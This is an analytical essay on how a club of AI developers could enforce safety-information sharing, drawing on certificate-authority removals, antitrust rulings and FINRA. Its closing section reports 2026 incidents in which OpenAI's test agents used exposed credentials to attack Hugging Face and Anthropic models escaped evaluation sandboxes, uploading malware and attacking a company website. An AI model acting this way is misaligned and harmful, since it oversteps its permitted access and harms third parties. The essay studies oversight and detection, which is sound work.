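Mozilla's record of the Symantec case is a good model for a club judging one of its own members. It lists 17 allegations, each with Symantec's answer and Mozilla's conclusion. Mozilla withdrew two of them and treated several others as minor. It also decided that acting on the bad audit results alone would be unreasonable, because it had seen them at the time and had not objected. A club that overlooks a large member's early offences may find it harder to punish those offences later.

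#### The first plan and the objections

On 23 March 2017 Google proposed three penalties for Symantec. Chrome would gradually lower the maximum age of the Symantec certificates it accepted from 33 months to nine. New Symantec certificates could be valid for no more than nine months. Chrome would also stop displaying company names for Symantec's Extended Validation certificates for at least a year, which would affect customers such as PayPal.

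Google had ruled out removing Symantec at once because visitors would have seen so many errors that they might have learned to ignore security warnings. It also worried that if only one browser rejected a site, people would blame the browser. Browser makers therefore have their own collective action problem, since the first to punish a large certificate authority risks annoying its own users while competitors' browsers still load the affected sites.

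Website owners replied that the plan would punish them for Symantec's mistakes. One called Google an evil bully and argued that it could make Symantec redo its checks without breaking anything. Others said they couldn't tell from the schedule when their sites would fail.

Symantec (2017) said its large customers had different problems. Some had built devices and phone apps that would accept only Symantec certificates, so replacing a certificate meant rewriting the software. Some said that just planning a move could take months or years, because nobody had kept track of everything that depended on the certificates. Symantec said these companies had little voice in the debate because they rarely let employees comment in public. Symantec had an obvious interest in making removal sound dangerous, but later events showed that slow customers were a real problem.

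Symantec offered to have more frequent audits, get outside checks on its partners' work and recheck who controlled each site after nine months. Google had already written to Symantec's chief executive with advice on what a convincing proposal would need, and had named DigiCert, GoDaddy and GlobalSign as certificate authorities that had recently responded well to incidents.

#### The final plan

*Google Plan for Symantec posted* (Markham, 2017) relayed Google's second plan to Mozilla's mailing list. This plan was easier on customers than the first, because new certificates could last as long as anyone else's and keep their Extended Validation status. But independent authorities would do the checking and issuing in Symantec's place until it had built a new system that browser makers were willing to trust.

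This is a more encouraging kind of renegotiation than the one game theorists worry about. Talks after the offence led Google to drop the penalties that hurt bystanders and to become stricter with Symantec. Google could do this because Symantec's customers needed certificates and didn't care who had checked the paperwork. Symantec said the new plan would cause less disruption and promised to study it.

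Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson supported the general approach but questioned the use of outsiders. She was most concerned about Symantec's partners, so she would have preferred Symantec to do the checks with its own staff under closer audit.

The dates took another two months to settle. Symantec asked for a single deadline of 1 May 2018 for the older certificates. Mozilla had proposed 1 December 2017. Google chose 17 April 2018, partly because many companies freeze changes to their websites around the end of the year. As Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, explained to Mozilla's community, acting sooner would have meant taking the lead on the risk of broken sites, which needed wider approval inside Mozilla. Firefox ended up following close to Google's schedule. The main steps, with the dates from Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) for those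 in Chrome, were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2017 | Google publishes its first proposal |
| 27 July 2017 | Google announces the final schedule |
| 2 August 2017 | Symantec agrees to sell the business to DigiCert |
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over issuing, and Chrome will not trust later certificates from the old system |
| About 17 April 2018 | Chrome stops trusting Symantec certificates from before June 2016 |
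| About 23 October 2018 | Chrome stops trusting everything else from the old system |

Google's plan exempted a few independently run authorities that depended on Symantec's system. The exemption appears to have covered Google and Apple, the only two companies still in the Symantec programme for customers that issued their own certificates. Google was therefore a customer of the company it was judging, and the schedule it wrote left its own certificates working. The exemption had a reasonable technical basis, since the plan required these authorities to have separate operations and audits. A safety club would still do well to keep a member from deciding a case in which it has that much at stake.

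Symantec never built the new system. Six days after the final schedule came out, it announced the sale of its certificate business to DigiCert, one of the authorities Google had held up as an example. The price was about $950 million in cash and a stake of about 30 percent in DigiCert (Symantec 2017). Thoma Bravo's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec's Website Security and Related PKI Solutions* confirms that the sale closed on those terms.

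The sale price makes it hard to judge how severely Symantec was punished. It lost its place in the market, but its customers and staff were still worth a great deal to a firm that browsers trusted. An AI developer expelled from a safety club would be in a stronger position, since it could keep its whole business.

In the autumn of 2018, well over 1 percent of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox was about to reject, despite the long notice and DigiCert's offer to replace them free of charge. Mozilla accepted some extra risk and postponed the last step by one version, as it announced in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. Google carried out its plan in stages, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists by Chrome version.

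### WoSign and Entrust

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, lost its place more quickly in 2016. Mozilla found that WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated security method and had concealed its purchase of another authority, StartCom. Mozilla let WoSign suggest a remedy, but then stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom. Google did the same, and later rejected their old certificates too. Markham (2017) recalled WoSign's chance to suggest a remedy when he gave Symantec the same chance.

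Expulsions hurt some customers, even though they could switch to other authorities. During the argument over Symantec, a former StartCom customer complained that American authorities charged more than ten times as much and that none offered an equivalent product.

Entrust's removal in 2024 shows that a long series of modest failures can lead to expulsion. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of broken rules and unmet promises. Mozilla had asked Entrust for a report by 7 June with clear and measurable targets (Wilson, 2024). In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Ben Wilson (2024) found the report's commitments much the same as those Entrust had made in 2020 and then broken. Entrust had kept its place for four years after the 2020 commitments, but the new ones did not prevent its removal.

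Entrust said in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misread the rules, and that its attempts to fix the problem had led to further faulty certificates that posed no security risk. That may well be true, but Google was judging whether it could rely on the company in future, and for that purpose repeated incompetence can be as bad as deceit. A safety club could apply the same test to a developer that kept failing to report flaws. The club wouldn't have to prove intent, which would be very difficult from outside the company.

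This time Google gave about four and a half months' notice and blocked only new certificates, so sites could keep their existing ones until they expired. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, warned that the damage would still spread, because a lot of software besides Firefox uses Mozilla's list of trusted authorities.

Entrust arranged to keep vetting customers while another authority, SSL.com, issued the certificates and answered for any mistakes. Mozilla supported this. Entrust then sold its certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo (Entrust, 2025), which had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system by September 2025 (Sectigo, 2025).

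These removals have not prevented problems at every other authority. According to *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the certificate blog Unmitigated Risk, Google announced in 2025 that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary after a year of worrying behaviour. The threat of removal was plainly credible by then and may have made other authorities more careful, but it can't prevent failures that managers don't notice or don't know how to fix.

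### What made removal bearable

The browser makers were able to remove Symantec mainly because its customers could get certificates elsewhere. Advance notice gave them time to switch, and the phased schedule spread out the work and dealt with the riskiest certificates first, but neither would have helped much without other authorities to issue replacements.

If a safety information club expelled its largest developer, A in the earlier example, no one could replace A's findings the way DigiCert replaced Symantec's certificates, and a longer notice period would not change that. Notice might even make things worse. Symantec's existing certificates kept working during its notice period, but A would have little reason to share anything once it knew it would be expelled.

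Giving A notice could still be useful if A could avoid expulsion by improving. The club might also borrow Google's idea of taking a task away from an offender without expelling it. If A had hidden findings, an outside team could read its incident logs and decide which incidents to report to the club, while A remained a member and kept receiving warnings. The other members would lose nothing and might receive more than before. But Symantec accepted outside control because browsers would otherwise have rejected its product, and a small club cannot put comparable pressure on A.

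The browser makers also didn't need information from the certificate authorities they removed. Removing Symantec was somewhat inconvenient for Google and risked complaints from Chrome users, but it didn't reduce the warning Google got of attacks. These cases are therefore good evidence that a powerful outsider will punish a big firm, but they are little help in judging whether a group of firms will punish one whose findings they use.

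### Programmes that share security information

Microsoft's Active Protections Program shares information more like a safety club's. It gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the fixes come out, so that the companies can prepare their own defences. In March 2012, code for exploiting one of these flaws appeared on a Chinese website. Microsoft investigated and in May removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

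Microsoft took a milder measure in 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software. It stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, where firms have to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead get a general description at the same time as the fix. This resembles the partial suspension discussed earlier, but it applies to a whole class of members, so Microsoft didn't have to show that any one member had leaked.

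Both decisions were fairly easy for Microsoft because the information flows mostly outwards. Microsoft finds or receives reports of flaws in its own products and can choose who hears about them early. Cutting off a member may leave that member's customers less well protected, but Microsoft doesn't lose a source it relies on. DPTech's offence also differed from free-riding in a safety club, because it was a leak, which leaves evidence that a withheld finding doesn't.

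Some newer security firms were free-riding on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks suspicious files with dozens of companies' antivirus scanners. They used the other companies' results without adding a scanner of their own. In May 2016 VirusTotal announced that security companies would have to add their scanners to the public service to keep receiving those results. CrowdStrike, one of the newer firms, added its scanner that August, though it may have had other reasons.

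VirusTotal's rule excluded companies for not contributing, which is the kind of exclusion a safety club would need. VirusTotal could apply it without investigating anybody, because everyone can see whether a company's scanner is on the site, though it is much harder to tell whether the company has contributed its best one. VirusTotal also had so many contributors that losing any one of them would do little harm, and the firms most exposed to the rule were by definition those that contributed nothing.

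The Cyber Threat Alliance is the closest of these programmes to a safety club, because its members are rival security companies that exchange information about attacks. Companies must share a minimum amount to be members, which in the early days was 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. The alliance later moved to a points system that gives more credit for useful context, such as how an attack works, so members gain less from sending large numbers of trivial samples.

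Security companies come across new malicious software every day, so one that sends nothing is almost certainly withholding findings, whereas an AI developer that sends nothing for a month may have found nothing. A minimum would also do little about A, because A could withhold half its findings and still easily meet any minimum that the small members could manage. The club could set a higher minimum for A, but the members would first have to agree on how much A should be finding.

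## What the law allows a club of competitors to do

Google could stop trusting Symantec without asking any other browser maker. Competitors in a safety information club would have to decide together whether to expel a member, and jointly refusing to deal with another firm may be a group boycott. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some boycotts *per se*, meaning without asking how much harm they did or why the firms acted. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A firm that wins such a case can collect three times what it lost.

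### A news club that shut out its members' rivals

The Associated Press (AP) of the 1940s had much in common with a safety information club. More than 1,200 newspapers belonged to it. Each had to send it local news promptly and give that news to nobody outside the association. The board could fine a member $1,000 or suspend it, and the members could expel a paper for anything they thought harmful to the AP, with no right of appeal.

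The government objected mainly to how the AP admitted members. The board could admit a paper for free if it competed with no existing member. A paper that did compete needed its rival's consent, or else a majority vote of the members and a large payment. In New York's morning market, that payment would have been about $1.4 million.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these by-laws restrained trade on their face, so the government didn't have to prove that they had already hurt anyone. A publisher can generally sell its own news to whomever it likes, but these publishers had combined to keep theirs from competitors. Their papers had about 83 percent of the country's English-language daily circulation. The defendants argued that AP news was not indispensable, since other agencies sold news and some papers managed without the AP. The Court rejected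 indispensability as the test because a paper without AP news was still likely to be at a disadvantage.

The AP could still restrict admission, as long as members had no power over their own competitors' applications and the by-laws barred members from considering the effect on competition. The Court also declined to hold that the ban on giving news to outsiders was illegal by itself, although the AP had to suspend the ban until it changed its admission rules. This is somewhat reassuring for a safety club that wants to keep its findings confidential, but the club should be more careful about letting a developer's closest competitor vote on that developer's expulsion.

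### A firm cut off without a hearing

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas. Neither belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, but they had private telephone lines to several member firms, which gave them current prices immediately. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning, and when he telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, officials told him they did not disclose their reasons. According to his side, one firm soon stopped operating and the other shrank badly.

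In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that cutting members' telephone lines to Silver's firms would ordinarily have been a per se illegal boycott. The Exchange relied on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required exchanges to police their members. The majority accepted that this duty could excuse some restraints, but only those the Act needed to work. Punishing a firm without telling it the charge or hearing its answer did not serve the Act's aims, so the Exchange was liable even if it had good reason to distrust Silver. Justice Stewart objected in dissent that a proven swindler could now collect triple damages because an exchange had skipped a hearing.

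The majority held that the members' advance promise to obey the Exchange's orders did not excuse them. Developers therefore can't make an expulsion lawful just by signing a charter that allows it. The members' willingness to keep trading with Silver in other ways did not excuse them either. A club that cut a developer off from safety findings could still be running a boycott, even if its members kept doing other business with that developer.

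### Expulsion from a buying cooperative

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. In 1978 its members expelled a member called Pacific without notice, reasons or a hearing. Northwest later said that Pacific had broken the rules by not reporting a change of ownership. Pacific replied that everyone had known about the change and that the other members were punishing it for also running a wholesale business.

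Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the same price as members. It mainly lost a yearly rebate, which was about $10,000 in its last year, when Pacific's sales were about $7.6 million.

An appeals court took *Silver* to mean that the lack of a hearing made the expulsion illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), all seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court who took part disagreed. They held that *Silver* depended on the 1934 Act and that antitrust law does not itself require joint ventures to hold hearings, so whether a hearing took place doesn't determine whether an expulsion is legal.

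The justices added that a cooperative has to enforce reasonable rules to work at all, and a disclosure rule like Northwest's could well be one. Courts should therefore apply the rule of reason unless the expelled firm shows that the cooperative has market power, or exclusive access to something a firm needs to compete effectively. Pacific had shown neither. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to review the trial judge's finding that competition had not suffered.

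### Whether expulsion is safest where it matters least

The 1985 ruling seems to put clubs in an awkward position, because expulsion is legally safest when the expelled firm loses little, which is also when the threat of it deters least. This generally holds, but antitrust law is concerned with a firm's ability to compete rather than its ability to operate safely. A developer that misses a warning about biological misuse may become more dangerous without losing a single customer, so expelling it could pose a serious risk to the public even if a court considered the harm to competition fairly minor.

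The conflict is sharper when outsiders reward membership. The 1985 opinion lists boycotts that the Court had condemned automatically, including one in which firms denied a competitor a necessary product certification. If large customers bought only from club members, expulsion would be a much stronger threat, but it would also look much more like that boycott.

A club also can't defend itself by arguing that firms can manage without it, since the Court rejected the AP's claim that papers could do so. A club of the leading developers would probably have market power even if its findings were not essential. Its best defence is that members would stop sharing if withholding had no consequences. According to the 1985 opinion, the firms in the earlier boycott cases generally had no plausible argument that their conduct made markets work better.

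In the example with one large developer, A, and three small ones, the law may be less of an obstacle to expelling A than to expelling a small member. Three small firms probably couldn't shut the market leader out of the market, and A gains only 2 a month from the club while each of them gains 5.5. The legal risk is greater if a rival of A's size votes to expel it, because A could then argue that safety was a pretext for hurting a competitor. The justices said in Pacific's case that a motive like that might be "more troubling".

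Even a doubtful claim would give A something to bargain with. Suppose the club expelled A for a year and a court then ruled against the club. A would have lost 24, so the three small members would owe 72 between them, or 24 each, which is more than four months of the club's value to a small member. A could offer to drop the lawsuit in return for readmission, and the others already have good reason to want A back.

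A brief or partial suspension does less damage and should be easier to defend, though the 1985 opinion leaves open the possibility that merely treating a firm worse than its competitors could be illegal per se if the disadvantage were severe. Each small member could also decide by itself to send A less information, as the sugar refiners did when they matched one another's violations. Antitrust law generally leaves a firm free to choose whom it deals with, but firms that had just discussed A's conduct at a club meeting would struggle to prove they had decided separately.

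### What notice, a hearing and written grounds add

American antitrust law does not generally require a hearing, but a club would be unwise to skip one. The minutes of Northwest's meeting did not make clear why the directors wanted Pacific out, so the two sides were still arguing in court about the motive years later. If a club wrote down its reasons before the vote and tied them to a specific rule, the expelled member would find it harder to claim that the reasons were invented afterwards. However, the document could be disclosed in a later lawsuit.

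A hearing should reduce mistakes too. As the majority in *Silver* pointed out, accusers take more care when they have to state the basis of a charge, and an accused firm can often explain the evidence away. This matters a great deal to a club with only rough evidence of withholding. The majority also thought an exchange could hold a quick hearing and limit it to the parties and necessary witnesses. A safety club would need that privacy if attackers could still use the disputed finding.

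A private punishment can be unlawful even after a fair trial. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association in the women's clothing trade, had its own trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a garment copied a member's design. The US Supreme Court still condemned its boycott in 1941. The Court later compared the Associated Press to the Guild, objecting to private bodies that make rules for a trade and run their own courts to enforce them. A safety club would be in a stronger legal position if it punished members only for breaking its rules on sharing and left the rest of their business alone.

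### When the law makes firms belong

Congress can give a membership body much more power than its members could. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees how FINRA uses this power. The majority in *Silver* noted that the SEC and the courts could review discipline by FINRA's predecessor, and said that such review would raise a different antitrust question, which they left open.

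FINRA had about 3,200 member firms in 2025. It expelled one and suspended four, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), and ordered $17.1 million in restitution. Its fines totaled $74.2 million, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The table adds earlier years from FINRA's *Key Statistics*. The last column includes disgorgement, the profits from wrongdoing that a firm has to give up.

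| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Individuals barred | Fines and disgorgement ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 60.7 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 97.9 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 64.4 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 103.2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 75.6 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 77.6 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or roughly one in a thousand each year. It could easily bear those losses because it has thousands of other members and inspects them itself rather than relying on them to volunteer information. It also punishes individuals far more often than it expels firms, but a safety club has no power to bar a developer's executives from the industry.

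Small brokers have long complained that FINRA is harder on them than on large firms. According to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), the law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30 percent. CSG Law also found that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent since 2020, but FINRA says the increase was much smaller.

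These figures don't show how large the expelled firms were or what share of the fines large firms paid. Only about 150 of FINRA's members are large, so even if size made no difference, there would be a 38 percent chance that all 20 expelled firms were small or mid-sized. The published figures can't establish whether FINRA fines large firms for conduct that would get a small one expelled, though it may well do so.

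### The Banks and Schiff bill

AI developers have no comparable law behind them, and Just Security considers the fear of antitrust action a central reason why they don't work together more on security. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would address part of this problem. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

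1. Firms could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk, in good faith and for security purposes only.
2. Firms could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

The listed risks include theft of models by certain foreign countries, serious help with biological or cyber weapons, and AI that evades human control. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would probably qualify, but a safety club might also want to hear about jailbreaks that probably would not, such as one that only produced insults.

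The exemption would be a defence in court, so the firms would have to prove their good faith and their purpose. A firm that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. This could be difficult for a developer whose security staff also advise on new products.

The bill does not mention membership, suspension or expulsion, but it says that the exemption for sharing information must not be read to permit "boycotting". *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. An earlier House version, in a June document from the House Rules Committee (2026), had the same restriction. The bill doesn't define boycotting, so a club could argue that expelling a member for withholding information is reasonable enforcement of its rules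 and not a boycott. A court would probably have to settle that using existing Supreme Court rulings. The second exemption wouldn't help much either, because expelling a developer does not delay or limit any AI system.

Another clause could count against expulsion. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the firms if their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Cutting a major developer off from warnings about attacks might increase those risks. A club that kept sending urgent warnings to a suspended member would be in a stronger legal position.

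The senators introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). A companion bill is before the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had at one point also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

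## The rules of today's AI developer clubs

The main club of AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, has published no rule for dealing with a member that withholds findings, so most of the legal questions about expelling a developer are still hypothetical. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum as a non-profit in 2023, and its other two members are Amazon and Meta. In June 2026, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that all six were party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The full agreement is not public.

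### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm has to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly accept that these models pose serious risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release. Under the September 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, members also had to take part in workshops and other activities, and to help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. They did not have to share safety findings.

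The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement later, in March 2025, so it could contain a duty to share. The Forum's descriptions suggest it doesn't. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing". If each firm can choose what to share, a developer that keeps a jailbreak to itself breaks no rule, and the others have nothing to punish. But "voluntary" might mean only that nobody forced the firms to sign.

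The agreement covers three kinds of information:

1. Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt the data a model learns from.
2. Threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model and how.
3. Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

Reports on capabilities give away the most to rivals, so the agreement limits what recipients may do with what they learn. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, they may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a developer could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to fix a known weakness in its own model, but not to make the model more competitive. These limits would be hard to enforce, because an engineer planning the next product can't forget what a rival's model can do.

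The Frontier Model Forum's public pages contain no information about audits, suspension, removal or deadlines for members, or about who decides whether a finding is serious enough to share. According to *Our mission*, the Forum's board consists of representatives of the member firms, and the firms' fees fund its work. Members would therefore probably have to judge one another. There is no public information on whether an accused member could vote on its own case.

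A member might also lose its place if its models fall behind. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. It doesn't say whether it rechecks existing members against this definition. The other members would lose little by removing a firm for this reason, since its findings would mostly concern models weaker than theirs.

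### What the members have shared

In a February 2026 progress report, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had exchanged all three kinds of information. They had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. According to the May brief, the shared information also led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

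The Forum gave no figures in either document, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the members shared or whether one firm supplied most of them. The Forum's staff may know, but the Forum depends on its members' goodwill and money.

The best-documented information sharing is about attempts to copy members' models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors. One way to copy a model is adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, against the owner's terms of service. Meserole told Congress that this transfers the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards.

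The three companies also have a commercial reason to stop the copying. A firm that tells its rivals how to recognise a copying attempt reveals very little, and it may keep another competitor from catching up. Firms will share reports like these without the threat of expulsion. The exchange shows that rivals will use the Forum when sharing benefits them, but it's weak evidence that they would report an embarrassing failure of their own.

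### Sharing with developers outside the Forum

The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. This could prevent accidents, but it could also weaken the threat of expulsion. In the earlier example of a club of four equal members, each member received findings worth 6 a month and lost 3 by disclosing its own, so membership was worth 3 a month. If outsiders received half of the members' findings without contributing anything, they would also gain 3, and an expelled member would lose nothing. If outsiders received a quarter, an expelled member would lose 1.5 a month.

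The plan's effect depends largely on what the Forum asks for in return, which it hasn't announced. If outsiders had to contribute as much as members do, the plan would simply make the club larger. The Forum could also send outsiders only urgent warnings, which a partly suspended member would keep receiving, and reserve the rest for members. Or it could bar expelled members from the outside arrangement, but it would then refuse warnings to a firm it had reason to worry about while sending them to firms that had never contributed.

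One likely candidate is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is not a member. The Forum has run its exchange without this major developer from the start and calls the first year's results promising, so a club can be useful without every leading developer. This doesn't show that a club could expel one and stay useful, because the Forum's members never had xAI's findings to lose.

xAI's absence may be better evidence about what an expelled developer would lose. The company was still prominent enough in September 2026 to be one of six that signed the White House accord. Lack of access to the Forum's findings plainly hasn't put it out of business, though it may have suffered failures that a warning would have prevented. It isn't publicly known whether xAI chose to stay out or failed to meet the Forum's criteria.

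### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

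The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that industry would have to provide most of the money, because such a body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

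The three companies originally wanted the government to take part. The White House had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it (李, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

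Under the current plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and certify independent auditors. It would also set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, and work out how they should keep their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided by late September whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some planners doubt it has enough resources.

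Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that, as of 28 September, the plan did not yet include SAFA's enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA therefore overstates SAFA's authority. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, but no US statute yet backs a similar body for AI, and a developer that disliked SAFA's verdict could leave.

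Even so, SAFA could have a sanction that the Forum lacks. If a developer broke the reporting standard, SAFA could say so publicly or refuse to accept the developer's auditor. Other developers wouldn't lose any safety findings as a result, so they would have less reason to protect the offender than if the Forum were about to expel it. The sanction would work much like a bad grade from INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. But INPO's grades mattered partly because a regulator and an insurer backed it, and a bad report from SAFA would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments acted on it.

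SAFA would do better to rely on its own auditors than on what developers tell the Forum, and developers would have to give those auditors access. According to the Forum's brief, firms will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to the authorities. They would probably be just as careful if a confidential report to rivals could become evidence in a SAFA case.

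#### Who would be bound by it

According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold itself, and its membership rules were undecided. A standards body could not discipline Meta if Meta were not a member, and its members might complain about bearing costs that a competitor avoided.

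Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that SAFA would keep smaller firms out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies writing them. His complaint is hard to dismiss when three competitors are planning tests that others may have to pass. The working group has considered outsiders for the top jobs, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though it had not approached everyone on its list. An outsider might stand up to the companies better than a board of their own representatives, but would still depend on them for money.

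OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies don't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). He may be right about writing standards together, but jointly penalising a rival is riskier, as the boycott cases show. In June, Meserole was less confident even about sharing information, and asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law.

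### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

Neither body can punish withholding that it never discovers. The incidents that came to light in 2026 give some idea of how withholding is discovered. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing found exposed credentials and used them to attack Hugging Face while trying to solve the test tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and two later accounts, Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

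| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel exposed credentials, and realises that its agents were behind the attack |
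| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research firms publish technical reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it on 16 July, four days before realising that its own agents were responsible. A club that accused OpenAI of withholding information that week would have been wrong, because OpenAI did not yet know of its role. To tell ignorance from concealment, a club needs records of both when an incident happened and when the member's staff learned of it.

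OpenAI was reasonably quick once it knew. It went public two days after noticing the suspicious activity, which would have met the 72-hour deadline browser makers set for certificate authorities. It took another 36 days to publish the technical report, well over the 14 days certificate authorities get, but escaped AI agents are probably harder to investigate than faulty certificates.

Anthropic searched its own records, 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, and found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet during an evaluation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly. One model uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

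This is encouraging for monitoring because it shows that a developer that keeps its transcripts can find rare incidents long after they happen. An outside auditor with the same access could run the same search. All four cases came from evaluations that one outside partner had built. Such a partner could serve several developers, so a prompt warning from one developer might save the others from the same mistake. The partner could also tell the club about an incident that a developer had kept quiet.

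These incidents don't show how likely a club would be to detect withholding. Nobody knows how many other incidents remain hidden, and an attack on an outside company is probably easier to discover than a jailbreak in a private file. OpenAI and Anthropic reported these incidents themselves, and no rival caught either of them withholding anything. The closest case to exposed withholding was OpenAI's ignored internal warnings, which the New York Times learned about from company emails.

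A club could learn more from attacks like the one on Hugging Face by asking its members about them. On 16 July the Forum could have asked every member to search its logs for signs that its agents were responsible and to send a signed answer within three days. The search might have helped an honest developer find the connection sooner. If the developer was dishonest, it would have had to sign a false statement, with a good chance that the victim's evidence would later contradict it.

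#### Gaps in the reporting laws

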